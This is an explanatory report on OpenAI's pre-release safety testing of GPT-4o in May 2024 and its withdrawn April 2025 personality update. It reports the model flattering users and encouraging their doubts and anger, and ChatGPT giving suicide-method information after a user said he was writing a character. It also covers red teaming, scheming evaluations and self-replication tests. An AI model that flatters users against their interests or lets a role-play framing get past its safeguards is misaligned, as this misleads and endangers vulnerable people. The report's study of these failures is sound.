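# Internal warnings before OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and its April 2025 personality update

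## How did OpenAI check a model before releasing it?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has twice released a version of its model GPT-4o after people inside the company had raised concerns. In May 2024 it launched the model although some staff complained that they had only about a week for the safety tests. In April 2025 it released an update that users in a small trial had liked, although some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

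OpenAI's pre-release checks, and which of them could block a release, determined how much influence either warning could have.

### GPT-4o and its training

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its new flagship model, on 13 May 2024. The launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024), introduced a single neural network that accepts any mix of text, sound, images and video and answers in text, sound or images. Spoken conversations with ChatGPT had previously used three separate models. One transcribed the speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third read the answer aloud, so the main model received only text, without any laughter or tone of voice.

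On launch day, users could enter text and images but get only text back. OpenAI held back the model's other abilities for weeks or months of further work, some of it on safety. The text model performed about as well as the older GPT-4 Turbo in English and code, at half the price for developers. OpenAI offered it to both free users and subscribers. It was ChatGPT's default model for a time and stayed in the product until February 2026.

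A model like GPT-4o is first trained to predict text from a large body of writing, but at that stage it has no consistent way of responding to users. It develops one in post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer explanation of the failed April update, describes two stages of this process. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people and existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the trainers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

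Those scores are the reward signals, and OpenAI uses many at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, others whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and others whether users like it. Which signals OpenAI chooses, and how much weight it gives each one, shapes the model's behaviour.

The weight given to each training signal can determine which reply a model learns to prefer. In a made-up example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 9 for correctness and 4 for how well users like it, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If correctness counts double, the frank reply wins by 22 to 19. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 14 to 13, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the signals themselves haven't changed. Real training involves far more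 than two signals, but a modest change to the signals or their weights can alter a chatbot's character without making it any more or less capable. The April 2025 update included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### The steps of the review

In the same post, dated 2 May 2025, OpenAI listed the checks that a finished candidate model goes through. The list describes the process in spring 2025, and OpenAI did not say how similar the process had been in May 2024. OpenAI specified the position of only the last step, which comes after the safety checks.

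OpenAI runs offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. These tests are easy to repeat on every candidate, but they find only the faults somebody thought to write prompts for.

Internal experts also do spot checks, known informally as vibe checks. These testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. They spend a significant amount of time using the new model and judge whether its responses feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI acknowledged the "element of judgment and taste" in this. Vibe checks are meant to catch what automated tests and user trials might miss, so they are most useful when their results differ from those of the other tests. OpenAI has not described a pass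 mark for them.

Safety evaluations came next, and they were the only checks on the list that OpenAI called "blocking", meaning that a model that failed them would not be released. Most of them focused on direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested how its models answered in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, but the post does not make clear whether a poor result there would also stop a release. OpenAI tested for hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress over time than to block a launch.

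OpenAI runs two further kinds of safety test on some models. If a model might be at the frontier, meaning among the most capable yet, OpenAI checks whether releasing it could enable severe harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Frontier models and models that introduce a risky new kind of product also go through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model cause harm or break its rules. An ordinary update to an existing model would normally meet neither condition.

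OpenAI runs a small A/B test last, when it already believes the model is probably an improvement. Some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

No rule required OpenAI to hold back a model because of a bad finding about its tone or personality. The offline evaluations included personality, and the vibe checks were largely about it, but the people in charge could choose whether to delay a model that testers disliked. OpenAI conceded that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. It also had no deployment test for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them even when this is misleading or against their interests.

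### New launches and the Preparedness Framework

How many of these checks applied depended a good deal on whether OpenAI counted a release as a new model or as an improvement to an old one. A new frontier model fell under the company's written policy for catastrophic risks, which at the time of the GPT-4o launch was the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

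Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. Each category gets two ratings, one before safeguards and one after. For the first, testers try to bring out the worst the model can do, for instance by giving a version without safeguards extra training for a particular misuse. For the second, they repeat the tests on a version with protections in place. Examples of such protections in OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments include refusals, removal of data, monitoring of use, and enforcement against users who break the rules. The model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category.

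OpenAI may deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards is medium or below, so a model rated high before safeguards may still be deployed if they bring its rating down. But OpenAI may keep developing a model rated high or below. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's ratings in the launch post, on a scorecard dated 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. The ratings were the same before and after safeguards. The table lists them next to the framework's description of a high rating, which would have kept the model from release.

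| Category | GPT-4o's rating | What a high rating would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With tools but no human help, the model finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets, or it carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | The model enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating one |
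| Persuasion | Medium | The model's content persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Low | The model can do open-ended, novel machine-learning work that counts as a significant step towards improving itself |

A medium rating for persuasion means roughly that the model's writing is as persuasive as ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. GPT-4o's medium rating was the highest the rule allowed, though OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the score as only "borderline medium".

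Persuasion is also the category closest to sycophancy, though the two are not very similar. The category was meant to cover a model's ability to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what its user already thinks. A model could probably become much more flattering without its rating on this scale changing.

OpenAI also publishes a system card for a big launch, a public report on the model's testing and risks. GPT-4o's came out on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Much of it concerns the voice features, which OpenAI had held back in May. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. According to the card, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the framework tests and the safeguards.

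### Mainline updates

OpenAI calls routine improvements to a model already in ChatGPT "mainline updates." By its count, GPT-4o had five major ones in its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training. The company typically tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one candidate, and evaluated it for launch. That last evaluation was important because adjustments that look harmless separately may behave differently together.

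The public learned much less about an update than about a launch. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* has six dated entries for general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, but doesn't indicate which five were the major ones. The entry for 12 August 2024 opens with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI then said that users tended to prefer the new version, that it was "not a new frontier-class model", and that the company could not yet describe in detail how the replies differed. Later entries briefly mention changes in style. GPT-4o began using slightly more emoji in January 2025 and fewer in March. The entry for 25 April, the update that OpenAI soon withdrew, mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds".

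When the March version came out, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) treated it as more than a small update. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison called it "a new model" and complained that the notes for what sounded like a significant upgrade amounted to a single tweet. The version had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. OpenAI's help page now has a longer entry for that date, but still under the heading of improvements to GPT-4o.

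The rationale for the difference in treatment is that the Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities, and a change of tone does not normally teach a model to build weapons. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI was to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. The triggers it named were a more than twofold increase in effective computing power and a major algorithmic breakthrough, both much bigger changes than a new mix of reward signals.

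OpenAI released a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update. It explicitly covers an incremental update if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. A footnote adds that fine-tuned versions of a model that has not reached the high threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy applies in doubtful cases. Under these criteria, the framework would not cover an update that changed little besides GPT-4o's personality, however large the change felt to users.

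The same revision replaced the old deployment limit of "medium or below", which OpenAI had still stated in February 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April version has only two thresholds, high and critical, and that a model that reaches the high threshold may be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. The thresholds may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra had come near the critical level for cybersecurity.

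OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, judging that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political uses of its products and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying how its models relate to people, including the models' effects on emotional well-being. When the update came out ten days later, none of that research was part of the pre-release checks. OpenAI later acknowledged that its work on mirroring and emotional reliance had not been incorporated into the deployment process.

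## What happened in the week of safety tests before GPT-4o's launch?

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Nearly everything publicly known about the week of tests before the launch comes from one Washington Post article of 12 July 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, which the Sun Journal also carried.

Three people familiar with the matter criticised the testing process to the Post, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, defended the process, also anonymously. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, responded for the company on the record. The Post's article quotes no emails, test logs or other internal documents about the tests, so both accounts depend on what people told reporters two months later.

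### The complaints

According to the three critics, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet it. Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. One critic said "We basically failed at the process" and objected that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe".

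The party is fairly weak evidence on its own, since any company has to send launch invitations ahead of time and OpenAI could have cancelled. The order of the decisions matters more. If leaders choose the date first and the model is finished only shortly before it, testers have to work in whatever time is left, and anyone who wants longer must argue for delaying a launch that the whole company expects.

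Testers compressed the work into a week "despite complaints from employees", according to the Post. The article does not say how many people complained, to whom, or whether they asked for a specific delay, and it does not name the leaders who chose the launch date. Plaintiffs have since alleged in court that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time, but the Post made no such claim.

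The employees in the Post's account expected GPT-4o to pass. Nobody in the article claimed to have found a dangerous ability in the model, or to have warned that one was likely. What dismayed many employees was that OpenAI seemed to treat its much-advertised new procedure as an afterthought. (The Wall Street Journal later reported doubts about one of the results, but that is a separate matter from what staff believed in May.)

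Their objection to hurried testing makes sense even if the model was harmless. A hurried test of a model that everyone thinks is safe will probably reach the right answer, but it prepares testers poorly for a later model whose safety is uncertain. Testers also need time to check whether a surprising result is real. So the complaint could be right even if GPT-4o's results were clean, and a bad result would not show that the complainants had foreseen it.

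### The preparedness team's account

The team's representative agreed that the evaluations took place within one week and that the timing was "squeezed". But he said a week was enough to complete them, and he described a lot of preparation that the critics leave out.

In April, once he realised time would be tight, he spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed on a "fallback plan". OpenAI would test the newest version of GPT-4o in the time available, and if the results were alarming, it would launch an earlier version the team had already tested.

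This plan partly answers the complaint about the party. OpenAI had a second version in reserve, so it could reasonably expect in April to launch something in May, and the tests would determine which version it released. The reserve version was also a less disruptive safeguard than a delay, so executives might have been more willing to use it.

The plan also allowed OpenAI to keep its launch date, but it would have protected the public only if the testers found the problem within the week. An odd result that they had no time to investigate would not have triggered the plan. The Post did not report what would have counted as alarming, or how much the two versions differed. The representative is the article's only source for the plan, and the article contains no comment from Murati.

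A few weeks before the launch date, the team began "dry runs", rehearsing the tests so that they could start as soon as the final model was ready. They scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which the representative said cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's August system card describes one test that needed human evaluators. Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, and OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research version of the model trained not to refuse. Recruiting people for such a trial can easily take longer than the trial itself, so booking them in advance probably saved the team several days.

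The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The representative described this warning to the Post as part of the preparation, and an early warning was surely better than none. It also confirms part of the critics' case, because the reviewers were short of time as well as the testers. Hurried reviewers can still recommend against a launch, but they have less opportunity to question a result or ask for another test.

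He said the preparedness team had the full support of top executives, and he denied that it had "skirted" the tests. But he acknowledged the strain, telling the Post that the team had come out of the launch saying "Let's not do it again" and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

### How much testing the week included

The week of tests was only part of the safety work on GPT-4o, since outside red teaming had begun well before. OpenAI's system card also describes Preparedness Framework evaluations "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch". The week that staff complained about was most likely this final sweep, although neither the card nor the Post article connects the two.

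Earlier tests are useful because a model that is far from a danger threshold in April is unlikely to cross it in May. But they can't fully replace tests of the finished model, which may have had further training since. How much the final week mattered therefore depends on how much GPT-4o changed between the last thoroughly tested version and the released one. OpenAI's system card does not describe those changes.

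The Post did not date the week either. The best clue is the 8 May date on OpenAI's scorecard. If the company had settled the ratings by then, the tests would have taken place in late April or early May.

That date is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI did not publish the scorecard until late July. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, a critical forum post, compared archived copies of the launch page and found the scorecard absent on 13 May and 24 July but present on 26 July, two weeks after the Post's article. At first the scorecard gave only an overall rating of medium, though OpenAI had promised a rating for each category. OpenAI published the category ratings with the system card in August, and the forum post's author then welcomed the release of most of the missing information.

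OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category, so it must have reached some view of the results by 13 May and did not necessarily invent the date afterwards. But readers had no breakdown of the ratings at the time, and because OpenAI published the date eleven weeks later, it is modest evidence of how far the review had got on 8 May.

### OpenAI's public replies in 2024

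OpenAI acknowledged a need for more testing time well before the Post's article appeared. In a safety update of 21 May, eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) listed ten of its safety practices and conceded that some would have to change before its next frontier model. One change was to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". OpenAI presented the extra time as a response to increasingly capable models and did not mention complaints about GPT-4o. Still, the change matches what both the critics and the preparedness representative later told reporters about the schedule.

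Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had made a related point three days earlier, in a note on X answering a departing executive. They wrote that they were not sure when future models would reach OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). For GPT-4o, by contrast, the fallback plan would have let OpenAI keep the launch date even if the newest version failed.

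In July, Held replied more firmly that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She said that, to meet its commitments to the White House, the company had done "extensive internal and external" tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She added that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

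The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treated the voice mode's late arrival as another sign of haste, because OpenAI had shown a feature it was not ready to release. Held presented the same delay as caution. Both readings are plausible, but the delay doesn't show whether OpenAI tested the text model properly, because the company released that version on schedule.

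Brian Schatz and four other senators cited the article in a letter of 22 July asking Altman whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about GPT-4o's risks, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a follow-up to the Post's investigation.

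That number does little to rebut the complaints about the rushed week, because it includes red teaming done after the launch. In May, OpenAI had put the figure at more than 70 experts. The last phase of red teaming tested voice conversations in the iPhone app. Red teaming is also separate from the framework evaluations that staff complained about. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, examined GPT-4o for dangerous autonomous abilities and for scheming (working around human oversight to reach a goal), but only after OpenAI had released the text version.

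Some retellings made the evidence against OpenAI sound stronger than it was. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the Post had quoted "multiple employees" admitting that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. In the Post article, both words came from the preparedness representative, who used "skirted" only to deny that OpenAI had done so. The Press Herald article correctly attributed "squeezed" to one representative, but it stated as fact that OpenAI had rushed the model out and undermined its White House pledge. The Post had relied more on what staff said they felt.

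### What Jan Leike and William Saunders said

The Post quoted two former employees by name alongside its anonymous sources. Both criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety, but their statements do not describe the GPT-4o tests.

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems far more advanced than GPT-4o, resigned days after the launch. In a post on X that Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May, he complained that safety at the company had in recent years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". Altman and Brockman answered this criticism the next day.

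Leike posted around the time of the launch and may well have known about the test week, but he was describing a long disagreement, and a different team ran the tests. His statement shows that a senior safety manager had lost confidence in the company's priorities by May 2024, but it contains no evidence on whether a week was enough to test GPT-4o.

William Saunders, a research engineer, worked at OpenAI for three years on the alignment team that later became Superalignment. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), he left in February 2024. That was about three months before the launch, so he could not have seen the final tests. In a podcast interview that the Post quoted, he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done "in service of meeting the shipping date" for a new product. The anonymous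 critics made a similar criticism of GPT-4o, but Saunders was describing what he had noticed earlier.

Saunders's best-known remark is even less specific. Tangermann quoted him in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* as saying he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI".

William Saunders made his most formal criticism on 17 September 2024, when he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He feared that the company would miss important dangers in future systems. He discussed o1, a newer model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, and did not mention GPT-4o.

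Saunders also testified that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This does not necessarily contradict the preparedness representative's claim of full support from executives, because the two teams did different work. Saunders's evidence is stronger for being given publicly and under his own name. It makes the critics' account of GPT-4o more believable because it describes similar behaviour from before they spoke, but it does not confirm any detail of their account.

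Some readers have also linked the test week to an open letter of 4 June 2024, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to warn the public about risks. The Post mentioned the letter directly after describing the staff's dismay, and Grassley took the article to mean that the GPT-4o launch had prompted people to speak out. The letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, mentions neither GPT-4o nor a compressed test. But it helps explain why the sources were anonymous, since the signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. OpenAI said it had released current and former employees from its non-disparagement terms in May.

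### Which claims are agreed and which are disputed

The two sides disagree more about how to judge the events than about what happened. No named person in the Post's article confirmed the claims that the table attributes to unnamed staff. These include the most reassuring details, such as the fallback plan, and the most damaging ones.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fitted the final framework tests into one week, and the schedule was tight | The critics and the preparedness representative | Accepted by both sides |
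| Later launches should allow more time for testing | OpenAI in May, then Held; the critics' complaint implies it | Accepted by both sides |
| Leaders set the May date, and some safety staff felt pressure to meet it | Three unnamed critics; Held conceded only that the launch was stressful | Rests on unnamed staff |
| OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the test results | One unnamed critic; OpenAI's quoted replies do not address it | Rests on unnamed staff |
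| Murati and other leaders agreed to a fallback plan, and the team rehearsed the tests | The unnamed preparedness representative | Rests on unnamed staff |
| The Safety Advisory Group had limited time | The unnamed preparedness representative | Rests on unnamed staff, though it counts against OpenAI |
| OpenAI failed at the process | One unnamed critic; Held and the representative rejected the charge of cutting corners or skirting tests | In dispute |
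| A week was long enough | The representative; employees had complained about the compressed schedule | In dispute |
| OpenAI kept its safety pledge to the White House | Held; the Post's follow-up said that the rush had undermined the pledge | In dispute |

Neither side cited a rule on how long the tests had to last, so they had no agreed standard for deciding whether OpenAI "failed". The representative judged the week by whether the team completed the tests, which it apparently did, while the critics judged it by whether the tests had a fair chance of changing the launch. The fallback plan is the best evidence that the tests had that chance, but outsiders have only one anonymous account of it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

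## Did the May 2024 tests miss anything?

No published result suggests that OpenAI overlooked a catastrophic ability in GPT-4o. After the launch, though, a safety researcher reportedly found that the model might be too persuasive to release under the company's own policy, and OpenAI blamed a flaw in the tests. The tests before launch also barely covered flattery, which users later criticised in the model.

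### Hacking, biology and autonomy

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, based mainly on results it published in the August 2024 system card. To test cybersecurity, the company gave the model 172 tasks from hacking competitions, standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each task. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones. It often chose a reasonable first approach but failed to switch to another when that didn't work.

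The autonomy tests examined whether the model could copy itself to another computer, improve itself or obtain resources. GPT-4o completed none of the replication tasks in 100 trials, although it managed individual steps such as logging in to a virtual machine. A few attempts passed the automated grader, but OpenAI checked them by hand and found that the model had failed. In one, it had set up a web server in the right format but ignored the requirement to generate the answers with a language model. A hurried team is likely to do fewer of these manual checks because they take time.

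The biology result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting when OpenAI used its most common answer from ten attempts. OpenAI also ran the trial with experts and novices, and concluded that the model did not help enough with creating a biological threat for a medium rating.

Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, examined the model after its launch, and their results support the low rating for autonomy. METR gave GPT-4o 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo used 14 tasks to test whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme in a catastrophic way.

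### How OpenAI measured persuasion

OpenAI measured persuasion with experiments on people. For the text model, it tested how much articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o changed participants' opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers, but it beat them in 3 of 12 cases. That put the text model just over the threshold between low and medium that OpenAI had registered in advance.

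The voice study had more than 3,800 participants in US states where forecasters rated the Senate race safe. OpenAI measured how much their hypothetical party preferences shifted after they heard an audio clip from, or spoke with, either GPT-4o or a human. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. A week later, the effects of GPT-4o's clips and conversations were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice model low risk, so the text result alone produced the medium rating.

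The voice study surveyed participants again a week later, so the whole study could not have fit into the final week of tests. That did no harm in May, because OpenAI was not yet releasing the voice features. But a company that leaves only a week for testing cannot learn whether a model's influence on people lasts.

### The later doubts about the persuasion score

The Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gave a less reassuring account of the persuasion result. It reported that teams had only nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. According to an unnamed source, safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, and she answered that the date could not change. Other sources said OpenAI had chosen 13 May to get ahead of Google's developer conference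 the next day. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this timeline. Kahn and colleagues wrote that they had independently confirmed those parts with multiple sources, but they did not specify which parts. In their article, the nine days and the long hours come from one person. The nine days are probably the same period as the "week" in the Washington Post's report.

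The accounts differ more on whether the team finished testing. The preparedness representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the evaluations. According to Fortune, the testing was not entirely complete or verified at launch, and the safety team had made only a preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe to release. A safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that it might deserve a high rating. If it did, OpenAI had released the model against its own policy.

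OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw and did not reflect the model's actual risk. This is plausible because, in the published results, GPT-4o's text had only just reached medium and had not beaten professional writers overall, so a high rating would be far from the other results. But outsiders cannot check the explanation, because the article does not describe the flaw and OpenAI's August system card does not mention any higher ratings.

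The company also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is weak evidence about persuasion in particular. OpenAI would probably notice if its model helped someone break into a bank, but a user the model talked into a conspiracy theory would have no reason to complain.

Even if OpenAI was right about the flaw, nobody identified it until after the model's public release, which supports part of the complaint about the schedule.

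### Red teaming and the voice features

The red teaming by outside experts was broader than the framework tests and lasted much longer. OpenAI ran it in four phases and recruited people from 29 countries. The numbers in the table add up to more than the total of just over 100 that OpenAI implied, so some red teamers probably took part in several phases. A single-turn conversation is one message and one reply, and a multi-turn conversation has several of each.

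| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, with audio and text | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Candidate versions with improved safeguards, which could also produce images | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates in the iPhone app's voice mode, with audio and video input | Multi-turn, in real time |

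OpenAI gave dates only for the programme as a whole, from early March to late June 2024, so it is unclear which phases it had finished by the launch.

Testing found faults in speech, the main feature that OpenAI had held back in May. In rare cases, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI responded by restricting the model to preset voices made with actors and building a filter that cuts off a reply if the voice departs from the chosen one. For the limited first release of the new voice mode, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing, as a copyright precaution.

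Other faults became less common with further training. An early version refused 83% of the requests to identify a speaker by voice that it should have refused, while the released version refused 98%. Proper responses to questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as intelligence or accent, rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI did not record how much of this improvement came after 13 May. Still, the voice work is a good example of how longer testing can help when testers explore freely and developers have time to fix what they find.

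The early testing also produced a warning about emotional reliance, which OpenAI did not score. Red teamers and internal users sometimes spoke to the model as though they had bonded with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases appeared benign but wanted to study how such attachments develop over longer periods and among more varied users. It suggested that a relationship with the model might help lonely people but also weaken healthy human relationships. It also recognised that a model that remembers personal details could both appeal to users and encourage dependence.

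This was the closest OpenAI came in the card to describing the later trouble with GPT-4o's personality. The card never mentions sycophancy, which is a separate risk from attachment. A flattering chatbot can mislead people who feel no attachment to it, and people can also grow attached to a blunt one. OpenAI did describe its models as "deferential", but it meant only that they let users interrupt them.

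### Single prompts and longer conversations

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, is suing OpenAI and argues that the company tested GPT-4o in the wrong way. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the model scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions with single prompts, but 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. They cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025.

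In a single-prompt test, the model receives one harmful request in a new conversation, and a grader marks the reply. In a multi-turn test, the request follows several earlier messages, which can change how the model responds. The user may have given an innocent reason, for example, or the conversation may have drifted gradually towards a dangerous subject. The *First Amended Complaint* includes such an exchange from March 2025. ChatGPT first responded to a question about suicide methods with crisis resources, then answered it after Raine wrote that he was building a character. A single-prompt test would have graded only the first reply and marked it as a success.

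The perfect score appears in the appendix to OpenAI's 2024 system card, which lists GPT-4o at 1.0 for self-harm in both text and audio. The 73.5% figure depends on the family's reading of the GPT-5 card. The family also describes both figures as success rates for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but in 2024 OpenAI measured whether the model's output was unsafe. A model can do well on that measure without recognising that a user is in danger.

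The two scores are not directly comparable, because the tests probably differed in difficulty as well as length. The family's description of the multi-turn test matches the Production Benchmarks, a set of realistic conversations that OpenAI introduced in 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes that set as highly multi-turn, and as more challenging and "less straightforward" than the standard tests. A harder test can lower a model's score considerably. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the older model o1 scored 1 on the standard test for self-harm instructions but 0.85 on a test labelled challenging, while o3 and o4-mini scored 1 on both.

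OpenAI warned in a later addendum to the GPT-5 card that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent average use, so the 73.5% figure does not mean that a quarter of real conversations about self-harm ended in dangerous advice. In that addendum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 80.5% for self-harm instructions, though the questions may have changed since GPT-4o was tested.

The test date also weakens any claim about the launch. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o repeatedly by August 2025, and the complaint does not identify which version scored 73.5%. The May 2024 version might have scored higher or lower.

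The family has a stronger argument that the perfect score was falsely reassuring. All three models in the o3 and o4-mini card scored a perfect 1 on the standard test for self-harm instructions, and OpenAI later reported another perfect self-harm score for ChatGPT agent. A test on which so many models get perfect scores is of little use for detecting problems in any of them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that the complaint quotes that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

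Red teamers held multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o from the second phase onwards, and self-harm was among their subjects, so the family goes too far in suggesting that OpenAI evaluated the model's safety almost entirely with one-off prompts. But OpenAI published no pass rate for those conversations, and much of the red teaming concerned the voice features. It is also unclear from the complaint whether OpenAI learned of the model's weakness in long conversations during the 2024 tests or in the months afterwards.

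### Would more weeks have found sycophancy?

More weeks of the same catastrophic-risk tests would probably not have found sycophancy. More attempts at the hacking tasks and a larger persuasion study would have given OpenAI more precise measurements of hacking and of changes in political opinion. To detect sycophancy, testers need a different kind of question. They could, for example, ask the model to assess the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check whether it gives more praise when the user is the author.

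OpenAI's handling of emotional reliance suggests that time alone would not have produced such a test. OpenAI had described the risk in August 2024, but a year later it still had no scored evaluation for it when it launched a new version of GPT-5. When OpenAI later ran its new tests, that version scored 50.7% for emotional reliance and 27.3% for mental health, and the October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI went on to simulate extended conversations to test emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. It could in principle have built something similar in 2024, but it would first have had to decide that these behaviours were worth measuring.

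The changes to GPT-4o after its launch weaken the link further. The version that testers found slightly off in April 2025 came from later post-training, so even a perfect sycophancy test at launch would have been run on a different model. To catch the later fault, OpenAI would have had to repeat the test on every update and act on the result.

The launch version may already have had some tendency to flatter users, though the evidence is thin. ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a later Wall Street Journal article of the same name on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o with users' choices between pairs of replies. Prerelease versions trained heavily this way reportedly improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Training on what users prefer can encourage flattery, but it is unclear whether the quoted passage is about the launch version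 or a later update.

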